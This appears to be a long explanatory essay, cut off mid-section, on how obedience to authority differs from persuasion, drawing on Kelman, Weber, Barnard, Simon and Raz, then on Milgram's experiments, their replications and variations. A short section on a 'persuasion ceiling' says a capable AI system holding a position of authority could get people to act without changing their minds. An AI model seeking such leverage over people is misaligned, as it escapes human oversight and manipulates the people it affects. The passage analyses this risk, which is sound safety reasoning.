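# Obedience to Perceived Authority: How People Come to Carry Out Instructions They Have Not Been Persuaded to Endorse

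## How obedience differs from persuasion

Obedience is following an instruction because it comes from a person or system seen as having authority. Persuasion is influencing someone by changing what they believe or value. Both can produce the same act, and researchers in psychology, sociology and philosophy have done much work to distinguish them.

Suppose an accounts clerk receives a consultant's invoice and tells the finance director she thinks the fee is too high for work the company did not need. He tells her to pay it, and she does. She has obeyed without being persuaded, and if a friend asks her that evening whether the payment was wise, she will say no. If the director had instead shown her that the consultant's work saved the company money, she might have paid just as quickly and made the same entry in the accounts, but she would have done so because she agreed, which psychologists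 call internalization.

The company's rules allow the finance director to approve payments, so his authority over the clerk is legitimate, meaning that an institution confers it. But the clerk complies because she believes he has that authority. Her belief gives him perceived authority, which a person can have without any backing from the rules. She would probably also make the payment if a stranger she mistook for the director told her to.

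### Kelman's three processes

For his doctoral research, published in 1953, the American social psychologist Herbert Kelman gave seventh-grade students a message about comic books that went against what they already thought, then asked them to write essays giving their own views. He pushed one group hard to support the message, with firm instructions and the promise of an attractive reward, and left another group much freer to choose. Kelman (2006) recalled in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* that the group under pressure conformed more in their essays, but questionnaires from before and after showed that the freer group had changed their minds more.

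Kelman soon found the distinction between public conformity and private acceptance too crude. Religious converts and victims of "brainwashing" clearly do change their beliefs, but the new beliefs still depend on outside support and never become fully integrated with the person's other values. Kelman (1958) therefore distinguished three processes in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*.

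Compliance, in his sense, is accepting influence to get a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. (In everyday use, the word covers any outward behavior that matches an instruction or request, whatever the person believes.) Identification is accepting influence to maintain a relationship that is part of how the person sees herself, either by meeting the expectations of a role or by modeling herself on somebody else. Internalization is accepting influence because the behavior fits values the person already holds. The clerk might pay because the director decides her bonus (compliance), because she thinks of herself as a loyal member of the finance team (identification), or because he has convinced her that the fee was fair (internalization).

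An observer can tell which process is producing a behavior by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behavior continues. Compliant behavior, in Kelman's sense, tends to occur only when whoever controls the rewards and punishments can observe it, directly or indirectly. Behavior based on identification occurs only when the person has the relationship and the role that goes with it in mind, but it doesn't require an observer. Internalized behavior occurs whenever the relevant values are at stake, unless other values or the demands of the situation override it.

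Kelman tested this in the experiment behind the 1958 paper. He played Black college freshmen one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as controlling things the students needed, one as attractive, one as credible, and the fourth, for comparison, as low on all of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one with the speaker in mind and able to see their answers, one with the speaker in mind but unable to see them, and one with neither condition. Kelman reports that the results matched his predictions. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change of attitude only when he could see their answers, those who had heard the attractive one showed it when they had him in mind, whether or not he could see their answers, and those who had heard the credible one showed it on all three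 questionnaires.

The experiment measured students' answers on a questionnaire after a persuasive message, and nobody gave them an order. Kelman acknowledged that he had built the model for one-off persuasive messages, and he thought it needed an important change when he extended it to legitimate authority. In ordinary influence, people act on their preferences, even under coercion, since a person who gives in to a threat prefers that to the consequences of refusing. A subordinate who accepts a superior's right to make demands instead feels obligated to comply. The superior therefore has to show only that the act is required, not that it is preferable. Kelman added that in practice authorities usually back up their demands with both the capacity to coerce and an attempt to persuade.

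This leaves a gap in the surveillance test. If the clerk pays because she believes the director is entitled to decide, she will probably pay even when he is away and nobody is checking, so the test would group her with people who agree with the payment. A better check is to consider what she would have done if the director had told her to hold the invoice back. A clerk who was simply obeying would have done so, while one who had become convinced that the company owed the money would at least have objected.

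People also differ in how they view orders. Kelman and Lee Hamilton surveyed Americans in 1971 about the trial and conviction of Lieutenant William Calley for his part in the My Lai massacre during the Vietnam War. A follow-up survey in Boston in 1976 included scales for three attitudes toward political authority. Value-oriented respondents, who expect citizens to judge and question policy, were more likely than the others to hold people responsible for what they do under orders and to be ready to disobey illegitimate ones. Rule-oriented respondents, who mainly want to follow the rules and avoid trouble, tended to deny that responsibility and to favor obeying, as did role-oriented respondents, who think a good citizen owes the government support. In Kelman's interpretation, the rule-oriented see obedience as a practical necessity, while the role-oriented see it as a moral duty. These are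 opinions given to an interviewer, so they are weaker evidence of how the same people would act if an officer were there giving the orders.

### Why institutions can do without agreement

A finance director would have little time for other work if he had to persuade the clerk to make every payment. He does not have to, because he holds an office with authority over her. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) called this legal authority. Under it, people owe obedience to an impersonal body of rules, and to an official only within the powers that the rules give the office. Weber contrasted this with traditional authority, which attaches to the person of a chief, and with charismatic authority, which attaches to a leader whom followers believe to be exceptional. One practical advantage of authority of office is that when the finance director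 retires, the clerk will take instructions from his successor on the first morning, before she knows whether the new director's judgment is good.

Weber defined obedience as acting on a command because of a formal obligation to do so, whatever the person thinks of its content. He knew that some people submit and others sympathize, but said the difference did not matter for classifying types of authority. It does matter a great deal when asking how much influence depends on changing minds.

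Weber also thought that large administrations need people who will act against their own judgment. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he argued that a civil servant's honor lies in carrying out a superior's order as conscientiously as if it matched the official's own conviction. The official may protest first, but carries out the order if the superior insists. Weber believed that the whole apparatus would collapse without this self-denial. In the same way, the clerk objects to paying the invoice, the director insists, and she pays it.

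Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company from 1927 to 1948, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that authority comes from the bottom of the hierarchy. Walsh and Brady, in *Chester Barnard revisited*, quote him as holding that the person who receives an order decides whether it has authority. He also wrote that even in the best organizations it is surprising "how generally orders are disobeyed."

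So Barnard had to explain why organizations work at all. Part of his answer was the "zone of indifference," the range of orders a person accepts without questioning their authority. Most of the invoices the clerk handles fall well inside it, since she has no view about them and no reason to form one. The consultant's invoice is nearer the edge. Barnard still saw a role for persuasion outside the zone. He advised executives that when an order seems to conflict with the organization's main purpose, they should explain why the conflict is only apparent, because otherwise staff are likely to carry it out badly or not at all.

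Barnard later thought he had made too much of authority. In interviews in 1961 he called it secondary and said that nearly everything depends on moral commitment, on people doing what they have taken responsibility for. *Barnard's Regret*, an article on this change of mind, proposes "ethical acceptance" instead of self-interested indifference to explain why members go along. This explanation fits the clerk rather well. She is not indifferent to the invoice, and she may pay it because she thinks doing her job properly includes respecting decisions that are somebody else's to make.

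Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, stated the idea in its most usable form in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), for which Barnard wrote the foreword. Simon held that a subordinate accepts authority when she lets a superior's decision guide her behavior without independently examining its merits. A superior who relies on authority needs only her acquiescence, not her agreement. Obedience therefore differs from persuasion in how the subordinate decides. A persuaded clerk pays because she has weighed the case for paying and found it good enough, while an obedient clerk bases her decision on whether the instruction came from the right person. The clerk in the example did examine the merits and thought them poor, but she did not let that judgment determine what she did.

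In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described authoritative instructions as content-independent reasons, an idea he took from H. L. A. Hart. The director's instruction gives the clerk a reason to pay, and the opposite instruction from the same director would have given her a reason to withhold payment. Arguments differ because the direction they support depends on their content, so the fact that the consultant saved the company money can only count in favor of paying.

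Content-independence does not by itself separate an order from a threat, because a blackmailer can also attach the same penalty to almost any demand. Raz also claimed that an authoritative instruction is meant to replace some of the person's own reasons, so that she no longer weighs them, whereas a threat only gives her another reason to weigh. He was writing about when people ought to treat instructions this way, and his main answer was that they should when following the authority makes them more likely to do what they already had good reason to do. Weber, by contrast, treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe, and people can strongly believe that an authority is legitimate even when it fails Raz's condition.

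### Payment and threat

Obedience depends on who gives the instruction and on whether the recipient thinks that person is entitled to give it. Payment and threats work differently, because anyone with the same money or means of punishment could get the same result. People often explain obedience by pointing to the clerk's salary and the director's power to have her fired, but if she acts for those reasons, she is responding to incentives rather than obeying.

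A large bank may be strong enough to force other banks into a cartel, but Weber did not call this authority, because it rests on economic power. In his view, it becomes authority if the large bank's managers can give the other banks orders, claim a right to have them carried out, and expect obedience "regardless of particular content," with supervision to ensure it. He conceded that the change is gradual.

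Real cases mix all of this. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber wrote that people obey out of fear and hope, along with many other kinds of interest, and he called the fear of losing pay or honor the final and decisive basis of a staff's solidarity with whoever holds power. Elsewhere he argued that material interest alone makes for an unstable relationship, and that a reliable system of authority normally also needs a belief in its legitimacy. These claims seem slightly at odds, but they are easier to reconcile if the salary explains why the clerk stays in the job and the director's position explains why she pays the particular invoice she is told to pay.

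Payment and threat also change how people receive orders. Managers-Net, a management reference site, summarizes Barnard as saying that incentives can widen the zone of indifference. Barnard also pointed out that an employee can reject all of an employer's authority by quitting, which a soldier cannot do. Kelman noticed that when a legitimate authority sets a penalty for disobedience, people can see from it that they have received an order and not a suggestion, in addition to the penalty discouraging refusal. A clerk who reads "failure to process this payment is a disciplinary matter" may be frightened, or may simply conclude that the instruction is not open to discussion.

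Obedience is hard to isolate. Finding that employees did as they were told shows very little about obedience if they would have been fired for refusing. This is one reason Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s became so well known. In the best-known version, most subjects gave what they believed were severe electric shocks when told to by a scientist who could neither dock their pay nor punish them.

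### The persuasion ceiling

The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because some people conjecture that there is a persuasion ceiling, a limit on how far any argument or message, however skilled its author, can change people's minds. Such a ceiling might limit a very capable AI system's hold over people if the system had to change their minds to get them to act. But people can act without being persuaded, as the clerk did when she paid the invoice. If an AI system could get people to act in other ways, for instance by holding a position whose instructions people carry out, a persuasion ceiling would not by itself limit what it could get them to do.

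## Milgram's basic experiment and its replications

In 1961 Stanley Milgram, a 27-year-old assistant professor of psychology at Yale University, began an experiment to see how far people would go in hurting a stranger because a scientist told them to. Unlike the accounts clerk who pays an invoice against her own judgment, participants had no salary to protect and would lose nothing by refusing.

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) described the first version of the experiment. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from in and around New Haven, among them postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and laborers, for what he called a study of memory and learning. Each man received $4.50 and was told that the money was for turning up, whatever happened next. Milgram also tested 43 unpaid Yale undergraduates, who behaved in much the same way.

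### One session

The subject met two men at the laboratory. The experimenter, a high school biology teacher playing a part, wore a gray technician's coat and looked rather stern. The other man was a mild-mannered accountant of 47 who pretended to be a second volunteer. The experimenter said that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, and had the subject and the accountant draw slips from a hat to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher," so the subject always got that role. Milgram thought the draw mattered because it led the subject to believe he had run the same risk of becoming the learner.

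The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in an adjacent room and attached an electrode to his wrist. When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter said they could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage. The subject then sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. Labels grouped most of the switches in fours, from "Slight Shock" up to "Danger: Severe Shock," and the last two switches were marked only "XXX." Pressing a switch lit a red light, set off a buzz and moved the needle on a dial. The subject received a real 45-volt sample shock from a hidden battery, but the learner never received any shocks.

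The subject read out pairs of words and then tested the learner's memory of them. For each wrong answer, the subject had to announce the voltage, give the shock and move up one switch for the next mistake. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers for every right one, so the voltage kept rising.

In this version the learner made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the subject to wait five to ten seconds, treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on. The learner pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the subject heard nothing from him.

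When a subject said he did not want to go on, the experimenter replied with up to four fixed prods, always in the same order and in a firm but polite voice. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on." If that failed, he said, "The experiment requires that you continue," and after that, "It is absolutely essential that you continue." The fourth prod was "You have no other choice, you must go on." This was untrue, since he had no power to make anyone stay. If a subject pointed out that the learner wanted to stop, the experimenter replied that the subject had to go on "whether the learner likes it or not."

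The experimenter started again from the first prod each time a subject balked. If the man still refused after the fourth, the experimenter ended the session and Milgram classed him as defiant. Milgram counted a subject as obedient only if he went all the way to 450 volts.

### Forecasts and results

Milgram described the set-up to 14 Yale seniors majoring in psychology and asked how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. On average they predicted that 1.2 of the 100 would reach 450 volts, and the highest prediction was three. Milgram reported in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists, asked about a version in which the learner first demands to be let go at 150 volts, expected most subjects to go no further than that point, 4% to reach 300 volts and about one in a thousand to reach 450 volts.

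In the first version, 26 of the 40 men went on to the final 450-volt shock. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, five refused to go beyond it, four stopped after 315, and five stopped between 330 and 375. When Milgram added spoken protests from the learner, 25 of 40 finished, and the experimenter stopped them only after they had given the 450-volt shock three times.

Milgram acknowledged that the students may have guessed badly because a written description could not convey what the session was like. But people watching through one-way mirrors underestimated obedience too. In *Obedience Lite*, Elms recalled watching about 100 sessions in the summer of 1961 as Milgram's research assistant. He and Milgram competed to predict which subjects would obey fully. They learned to spot moments after which a man would probably obey to the end, but their predictions never became fully accurate.

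Milgram had not expected the subjects to become so distressed. They sweated, trembled, stuttered, groaned and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the 40 laughed or smiled nervously, and three had uncontrollable fits, one so violent that the experimenter had to stop the session. An observer described a businessman who came in smiling and confident and within 20 minutes was twitching and stuttering. He pressed a fist to his head and said, "Oh God, let's stop it," but obeyed to the end.

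This distress is the first evidence that the subjects did not endorse what they were doing. Many also said they deeply disapproved of shocking a man who objected, or called it stupid and senseless, and Milgram concluded that they were often acting against their own values. Some obedient subjects stayed calm throughout, however, so the evidence from distress does not apply to everyone. People can also be upset by doing something they think is right, such as holding down their frightened child for an injection. When Milgram asked how painful the last few shocks had been, the average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale, though later critics have questioned how many subjects believed the shocks were real.

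A good check in the clerk's case was whether she would also have followed the opposite instruction. Miller reports in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that Milgram's subjects did this in a later variation, when they obeyed an order to stop giving shocks.

The procedure also made it hard to stop. In *Alive and well after all these years* (2011), Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University who later repeated part of the experiment, guessed that few subjects, if any, would have pressed the 450-volt switch if the experimenter had asked them to start there. Each shock was only slightly stronger than the one before, so a subject who wanted to stop had to explain to himself why this one was wrong when the last had been acceptable. Burger realized only in rehearsal how busy the teacher was. The teacher had to find and read each question, check the answer, correct it,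 find the next switch, announce the voltage and give the shock, and the experimenter prompted him whenever he paused. This left him little time to think about what he was doing.

### Replication and research ethics

Other researchers repeated the experiment in the United States and elsewhere. Blass (1999) compared their results and found that, on average, 61% of subjects in American studies and 66% in studies from other countries were willing to go to the highest shocks. Individual studies ranged from 28% to 91%, with no significant trend over time. These figures make it hard to argue that Milgram's result was peculiar to New Haven. They are less useful for comparing nations, because the researchers used different settings and different kinds of victim, and such changes had large effects in Milgram's own work. *Meta-Milgram*, by Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, puts the overall rate of full obedience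 across 21 of Milgram's conditions at 43.6%.

Most of this research took place decades ago, because new ethical rules soon made the full procedure almost impossible to repeat. In 1964 the psychologist Diana Baumrind argued that the experimenter should have stepped in when subjects showed such distress. Others objected to the deception, which continued after the session. Milgram arranged a friendly meeting between subject and learner, but Elms explained that most subjects learned then only that the shocks had been much milder than they seemed. They got the full explanation later, in a written report.

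Miller, a psychologist at Miami University who has written extensively about the experiments, thought the main ethical problem was instead that Milgram's prods directly challenge a subject's freedom to withdraw. The American Psychological Association's guidelines require researchers to respect a subject's wish to withdraw and to make this freedom clear before the study begins. Removing the prods would satisfy the guidelines, but it would also remove most of the orders that the experiment tests obedience to.

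At American universities, institutional review boards must approve research on human subjects. Elms had hoped to continue studying obedience after his doctorate but found that the new rules permanently prevented it. A television crew did later use the full range of switches, Scientific American recounted, but it filmed only six people, who thought they were auditioning for a reality show. Six people are too few to give a meaningful obedience rate, and people who hope to get on television have their own reasons to cooperate.

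### Burger's partial replication

Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, got approval to repeat Milgram's Experiment 5, one of the versions with spoken protests, by stopping at 150 volts, when the learner first objects aloud to the shocks. In Milgram's original, 33 of 40 subjects (82.5%) were willing to continue past this point, and 79% of those went on to 450 volts. Burger reasoned that he could estimate from people's responses to the first protest how many would have finished, without putting them through the most stressful part.

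Other data from Milgram's studies support this choice. Miller cites a 2008 analysis by the psychologist Dominic Packer, who combined eight of Milgram's conditions and found that about 37% of the subjects who disobeyed did so at 150 volts. The next most common stopping point, 315 volts, accounted for about 11%. Disobedience did not rise with the learner's expressions of pain, which Packer took to mean that disobedient subjects were responding to the learner's right to end the experiment.

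Stopping the experiment at 150 volts works as a test of obedience only because the learner speaks up at that point. In Milgram's first version, the learner was silent until 300 volts. All 40 subjects went past 150 volts and 35% of them later refused, so a researcher who stopped at 150 would have classed everyone as obedient.

Burger ran his study in 2006 with 70 adults. In the condition closest to Milgram's, 70% were willing to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's study. Elms had told audiences for years that he expected much less obedience in a modern study, but he conceded that this difference did not come close to statistical significance. With so few subjects, though, Burger could easily have missed a moderate real decline. In Milgram's study, 79% of those who continued past 150 volts went on to the end. If the same share of Burger's willing subjects had done so,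 an estimated 55% of his whole group would have reached 450 volts, but Burger stopped all of them long before that point.

Men and women obeyed at similar rates. Burger and his colleagues later searched transcripts of the sessions for unprompted remarks that suggested a subject felt responsible for the learner's suffering. Two-thirds of the subjects who stopped early had made at least one such remark, compared with 12.2% of those who obeyed to the end. Feeling responsible may have led people to stop, but some may instead have talked about the learner's welfare because they were already stopping and wanted to give a reason.

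In a second condition, Burger had the subject first watch another apparent volunteer refuse to go beyond 90 volts. He expected this to make refusal easier, since people in unfamiliar situations often look to others to learn what is acceptable, but it made no significant difference. This was surprising, because when Milgram had two apparent volunteers rebel, only 10% of subjects went on to 450 volts.

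Miller pointed out that the two conditions differed in at least three ways. Milgram used two rebels, who made a dramatic exit partway through, after the learner had begun to protest. Burger used one, who refused rather quietly before the real subject had given any shocks. Burger took his result as a sign of how strongly the situation pushed people to go along with the experimenter. Miller answered that if the refusal had worked, Burger could have credited the power of the situation for that too. The safest conclusion is that one quiet, early refusal was not enough, which leaves open what a louder or later one would have done.

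### Objections to the comparison

Elms called Burger's procedure "obedience lite." Earlier researchers had shown that people will follow mildly unpleasant orders, such as eating a stack of bitter crackers. Elms thought Milgram's work was important because subjects kept going while the learner screamed or fell silent, and Burger left that part out. He thought the omission made Burger's results much harder to apply to real cases, such as soldiers who carry out massacres.

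Elms also argued that Burger's precautions had probably raised the obedience rate. Burger turned away anyone who had heard of Milgram's studies, and Elms thought these people would have been among the most likely to refuse. Burger also rejected volunteers who seemed likely to find the experience upsetting. His sample shock was 15 volts instead of Milgram's 45. It felt like a slight tickle, which may have made the generator seem harmless.

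Excluding people who knew about Milgram's experiment makes Burger's group more like Milgram's volunteers, who could not have heard of it. It also makes the group less like the general population today, which matters more if the study is meant to answer the question in its subtitle, "Would People Still Obey Today?", than if it is meant to repeat Milgram's experiment. At least one precaution probably lowered obedience. Burger told subjects repeatedly that they could leave at any time and keep their $50, but then had the experimenter use Milgram's fourth prod, telling them that they had no choice. Miller wondered which of the two messages subjects were supposed to believe.

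Miller found the 150-volt stopping point convincing and would have kept it with far less screening, which had removed well over half of the volunteers. His more serious objection was that Burger did not report his subjects' emotions. Milgram had found that people obeyed at high rates while in obvious distress, and that their distress did not predict whether they would refuse. Burger reproduced only the obedience, which weakens his study as evidence about acting without agreement, because someone who calmly continues past 150 volts may not yet see anything wrong with doing so.

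Both critics still thought the method was worth using. Its absolute obedience rates are hard to interpret, but a researcher can compare results from two versions of the short procedure that differ in one respect. Miller suggested giving subjects time to think about the task or discuss it with others before they start. Elms was interested in personality, which Milgram had largely not studied. In the 1960s Elms had tested 20 fully obedient and 20 defiant subjects, and the obedient men scored higher on a scale of authoritarian attitudes, though most other measures showed little difference. Burger found some evidence that empathy and a desire for control affected how people responded, which other researchers could now investigate further.

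### The Polish replication

Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) used Burger's approach in Poland for the first experiment of this kind in Central Europe. In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, they concluded that obedience was about as high as in Milgram's studies. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they tested 40 men and 40 women aged 18 to 69, and 90% of them continued to the last of ten buttons.

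The team also varied the sex of the learner, and three times as many people refused when the learner was a woman. With a 90% obedience rate, only eight people refused in total, so the split was roughly six to two. The researchers said the sample was too small for strong conclusions.

Accounts of the Polish replication differ on the voltage of the tenth and last button. Smith's *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* (2017) says it was labelled 450 volts, while Pacific Standard's *Our Ongoing Willingness to Obey Morally Objectionable Orders* gives the maximum as 150. The lower figure is almost certainly right. It matches Burger's procedure, and Science in Poland reports that researchers there may repeat the experiment only up to 150 volts, with ten buttons and proper care for the subjects' mental state afterward.

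The 90% figure is therefore not comparable with the 65% who finished Milgram's first version. A closer match is the 82.5% who were willing to continue past 150 volts in his Experiment 5, though that may be a slightly harder test, because Milgram's subjects could press the 150-volt switch, hear the learner's protest and then refuse. Neither Burger nor the Polish team measured how many people would go to 450 volts, so those rates still come mainly from Milgram and the older studies that Blass compared.

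## Milgram's variations and where obedience collapsed

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment. He moved the learner closer, sent the experimenter out of the room, and brought in other people who obeyed, rebelled or gave orders themselves. The best-known figure is the 65% who finished the first version, but nearly everyone obeyed in some other versions and nearly everyone refused in others. Comparing the versions tells us more about obedience than any single rate does, because Milgram changed the circumstances while keeping the task much the same.

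Few people know all of Milgram's conditions. Haslam and colleagues checked ten social psychology textbooks and found that, on average, each mentioned fewer than eight of the conditions, and that nine conditions appeared in none of the books. They used Milgram's records at Yale to pool the 21 conditions in which obeying meant going on to 450 volts, leaving out two in which the experimenter wanted the shocks to stop. In the pooled conditions, 323 of 740 people obeyed to the end, which gives the overall rate of 43.6%.

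So most of these subjects disobeyed, as the same researchers stressed in The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram’s shocking obedience experiments*. But 43.6% is an average over the versions Milgram chose to run, and he designed several to make refusal easier. A different set of versions would have produced a different average, so the figure is a poor estimate of how obedient people are in general.

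*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, argues that psychologists' bleak account of Milgram's work rests partly on selective reporting, though it accepts that the studies demonstrate the influence of situations. Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) does omit five conditions from its numbered experiments. In those five, 65 of 160 people (41%) obeyed fully, so including them would hardly have changed the overall rate. But one omission matters, because subjects in that condition were told to shock a friend or relative, and most refused.

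The table lists ten of the conditions, with counts from Haslam and colleagues. It identifies them by description because their numbers differ between Milgram's book and his archive. Unless otherwise noted, the learner was in the next room and protested aloud.

| Condition | Went to 450 volts | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% | 80–97% |
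| Voice feedback (the standard version with spoken protests) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 47–76% |
| Office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 33–63% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% | 26–55% |
| Subject holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18–45% |
| Experimenter leaves and can be telephoned | 9 of 40 | 22.5% | 12–38% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% |
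| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5–36% |
| Two peers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4–23% |
| Subject chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 0–13% |

### How much 40 people can show

When two peers refused, 4 of 40 subjects continued to the maximum shock. If Milgram had tested another 40 people the same way, he might easily have counted two or seven. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. The method used to calculate it produces a range that contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

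The simplest formula gives a range of 1% to 19%, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 40), or about 9 percentage points. It works badly for small samples when the rate is close to zero. The Wilson method corrects for this and gives about 4% to 23%. The other intervals in the table also use the Wilson method.

Even the top of that range is far below 47%, the bottom of the range for voice feedback. The same is true of the conditions in which the experimenter left, the subject chose the level, the learner was a friend, or the experimenters disagreed. Holding the learner's hand down also lowered obedience by more than chance would plausibly explain. The effect of putting him in the same room is borderline, and the result for Bridgeport could easily be chance. Obedience was clearly higher when another person pressed the switch.

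The intervals for two rebellious peers, a friend, an absent experimenter and two disagreeing experimenters all overlap, so it is unclear from these data which of the four reduced obedience most. Milgram, however, wrote that none of his variations undercut the experimenter's authority as effectively as the rebellious peers did.

### Distance from the learner

In the voice-feedback version, subjects heard the learner through the wall. When Milgram seated him a few feet from the subject instead, the number who finished fell from 25 of 40 to 16 of 40. In another version, the learner received a shock only when his hand rested on a plate. At 150 volts he refused to touch it, and the experimenter ordered the subject to force his hand down. Twelve of 40 subjects did so and continued to the end. One of them, a 37-year-old welder, kept an expressionless face while the learner screamed beside him, and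 asked "Where do we go from here, Professor?" after the last switch.

Milgram offered several explanations for the decline. A subject who sees the learner feels his pain more vividly and finds it harder to put him out of mind. The learner can also watch the subject, and may become an ally against the experimenter. Moving the learner into the room changed all of these at once, so the experiments cannot separate their effects.

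The learner's words seem to have affected obedience less than his location did. Mentioning a heart condition made no difference, with 26 of 40 participants still going to the end. In another version, the learner agreed to take part only if the experimenter would let him out on demand, and 16 of 40 participants finished anyway. Milgram compared this with 20 of 40 in a version with a different pair of actors and said the difference might be due to chance. The difference is larger when compared with the 26 of 40 who finished with the original pair. It is unclear which comparison is right, and this affects several of his conclusions.

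In the friend-or-relative condition, the learner was still in the next room, but he was someone the teacher knew. *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience to Authority “Relationship” Condition* (Russell, 2014) reports that subjects came in pairs, with one becoming the teacher and the other the learner. Milgram then secretly told the learner the real purpose and quickly trained him to react to the shocks. Only 3 of 20 teachers finished. The blog Experimental History describes a session in which a father gave his son what he thought were 165 volts. It also notes that every learner agreed to deceive his friend because a stranger in a lab coat had asked him to, which is a milder kind of obedience.

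Obedience was highest when somebody else pressed the switch. The subject read out the word pairs while another apparent volunteer gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 subjects continued to the end. Milgram thought this resembled a bureaucracy, where most of the staff of a destructive operation do paperwork or load ammunition and never harm anyone directly. The companion's obedience might also have encouraged the subject. But when subjects gave the shocks themselves alongside obedient peers, 29 of 40 finished, compared with 26 of 40 alone, so the companion's example probably accounts for little of the increase.

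### Orders from a distance, and no orders at all

To test whether subjects were using the experiment as an excuse to hurt someone, Milgram let 40 of them choose any shock level after each mistake. Twenty-eight never went above the level at which the learner first showed discomfort, and 38 never went past 150 volts, where he first protested strongly. One used the 450-volt switch. The high shocks in the other versions therefore depended on the orders.

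Haslam and colleagues also point to a little-known version in which three teachers each proposed a shock level and the learner received the lowest one. Two of the teachers worked for Milgram and proposed an increase every time. The real subject could keep the shocks at 15 volts by proposing that level each time, yet 7 of 40 subjects let them rise to 450. Pressure from peers had some effect without any command from the experimenter, but much less than his orders had.

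In another version, the experimenter gave his opening instructions, left the laboratory and issued his orders by telephone. Only 9 of 40 subjects went to the end, compared with 26 of 40 when he sat a few feet away. Several kept using the lowest switch while assuring him that they were raising the voltage. Their behavior fits Kelman's surveillance test, which predicts that people who comply without accepting a demand will stop once nobody can see them. Lying also spared them an open argument. When the experimenter came back into the room, he could often get subjects who had refused by telephone to continue.

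A minority obeyed without anyone watching. One water inspector telephoned three times, came to believe that the learner was dead and still continued to 450 volts. Months later, he said of it, "I did my job." In a related version, the experimenter left recorded instructions, and 15 of 40 participants finished. Across the two versions without the experimenter in the room, 24 of 80 participants (30%) finished, less than half the rate with him present. The experimenter gave much the same reasons for continuing in person and by telephone. If those reasons had convinced people, the drop would be hard to explain, although someone can also argue more effectively face to face.

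### When authorities disagree

Milgram put two experimenters in matching gray coats at the control desk. At 150 volts, one told the subject to stop and the other told him to go on. Milgram's book reports that none of the 20 subjects went to the end. One had already quit, 18 stopped as soon as the disagreement began, and one gave one more shock before stopping. Some tried to work out which experimenter was the boss. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*, a textbook table, also lists zero.

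The reanalysis counts 4 of 20 rather than zero. Milgram's records divide this condition into two parts, and the first ended at 150 volts, so not everyone had a chance to defy the experimenter. Haslam and colleagues therefore used the second part, which the book's account leaves out. The zero is not comparable with results from sessions that could run to 450 volts, but both counts are far below the rate when a single experimenter gave the orders.

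In one variation, two experimenters tossed a coin to decide which of them would take the place of a missing learner. At 150 volts the one in the chair demanded to be let out, while his colleague insisted that the subject continue. Thirteen of 20 subjects went on to the maximum shock. The experimenter in the chair had started with the same status and wore the same coat as his colleague, but once he was strapped in, his objections had no more effect than an ordinary learner's.

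Milgram also ran two versions in which the experimenter wanted the shocks to stop and somebody else wanted them to continue. In one, the learner insisted on carrying on to prove his manliness. In the other, an ordinary man urged the subject to keep shocking the experimenter, who was in the learner's chair. All 40 subjects stopped. Milgram concluded that the source of a command matters and its content does not. This goes too far, because most subjects who chose their own shock levels preferred mild ones, so an order to stop told people to do what they probably already wanted to do. The subjects who kept going on an experimenter's orders are better evidence of obedience, since those orders ran against that preference.

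### Peers who refuse

When two peers rebelled, the first left his seat at the generator after the 150-volt shock and the second after 210 volts. By the time the second had left, 25 of the 40 real subjects had also stopped, compared with only 8 of 40 people working alone at the same point. Milgram (1965), in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, suggested that many people who worked alone came close to refusing, and that the rebels gave subjects in the group the extra push to do so. Subjects could also see that nothing bad happened to the men who refused.

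Few subjects recognized this influence. Of the 36 who defied the experimenter, 27 said they would have stopped without the others' example, and four clearly said the example mattered. But only 14 of 40 people stopped when alone, so many of the 27 were probably wrong. One man who obeyed to the end said he felt pressure to stop, but thought the experimenter needed his help even more after two people had dropped out.

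Open refusal by two people can lead most subjects to disobey an authority, but the single, quieter refusal in Burger's study did not.

### What the regression adds

Comparing raw rates can mislead when conditions differ in several ways. Milgram tested women in only one version, a fairly standard one, and 65% obeyed, the same rate as men in the matching set-up. The rate for all the other conditions together was 42%, but that includes the versions designed to make obedience difficult.

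Haslam and colleagues used logistic regression to try to separate the influences on obedience. They coded each condition for 14 features, such as whether the experimenter stayed in the room, and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of obedience with the others held constant. The odds are the number of people who obey divided by the number who refuse. With voice feedback, 25 people obeyed and 15 refused, so the odds were about 1.67.

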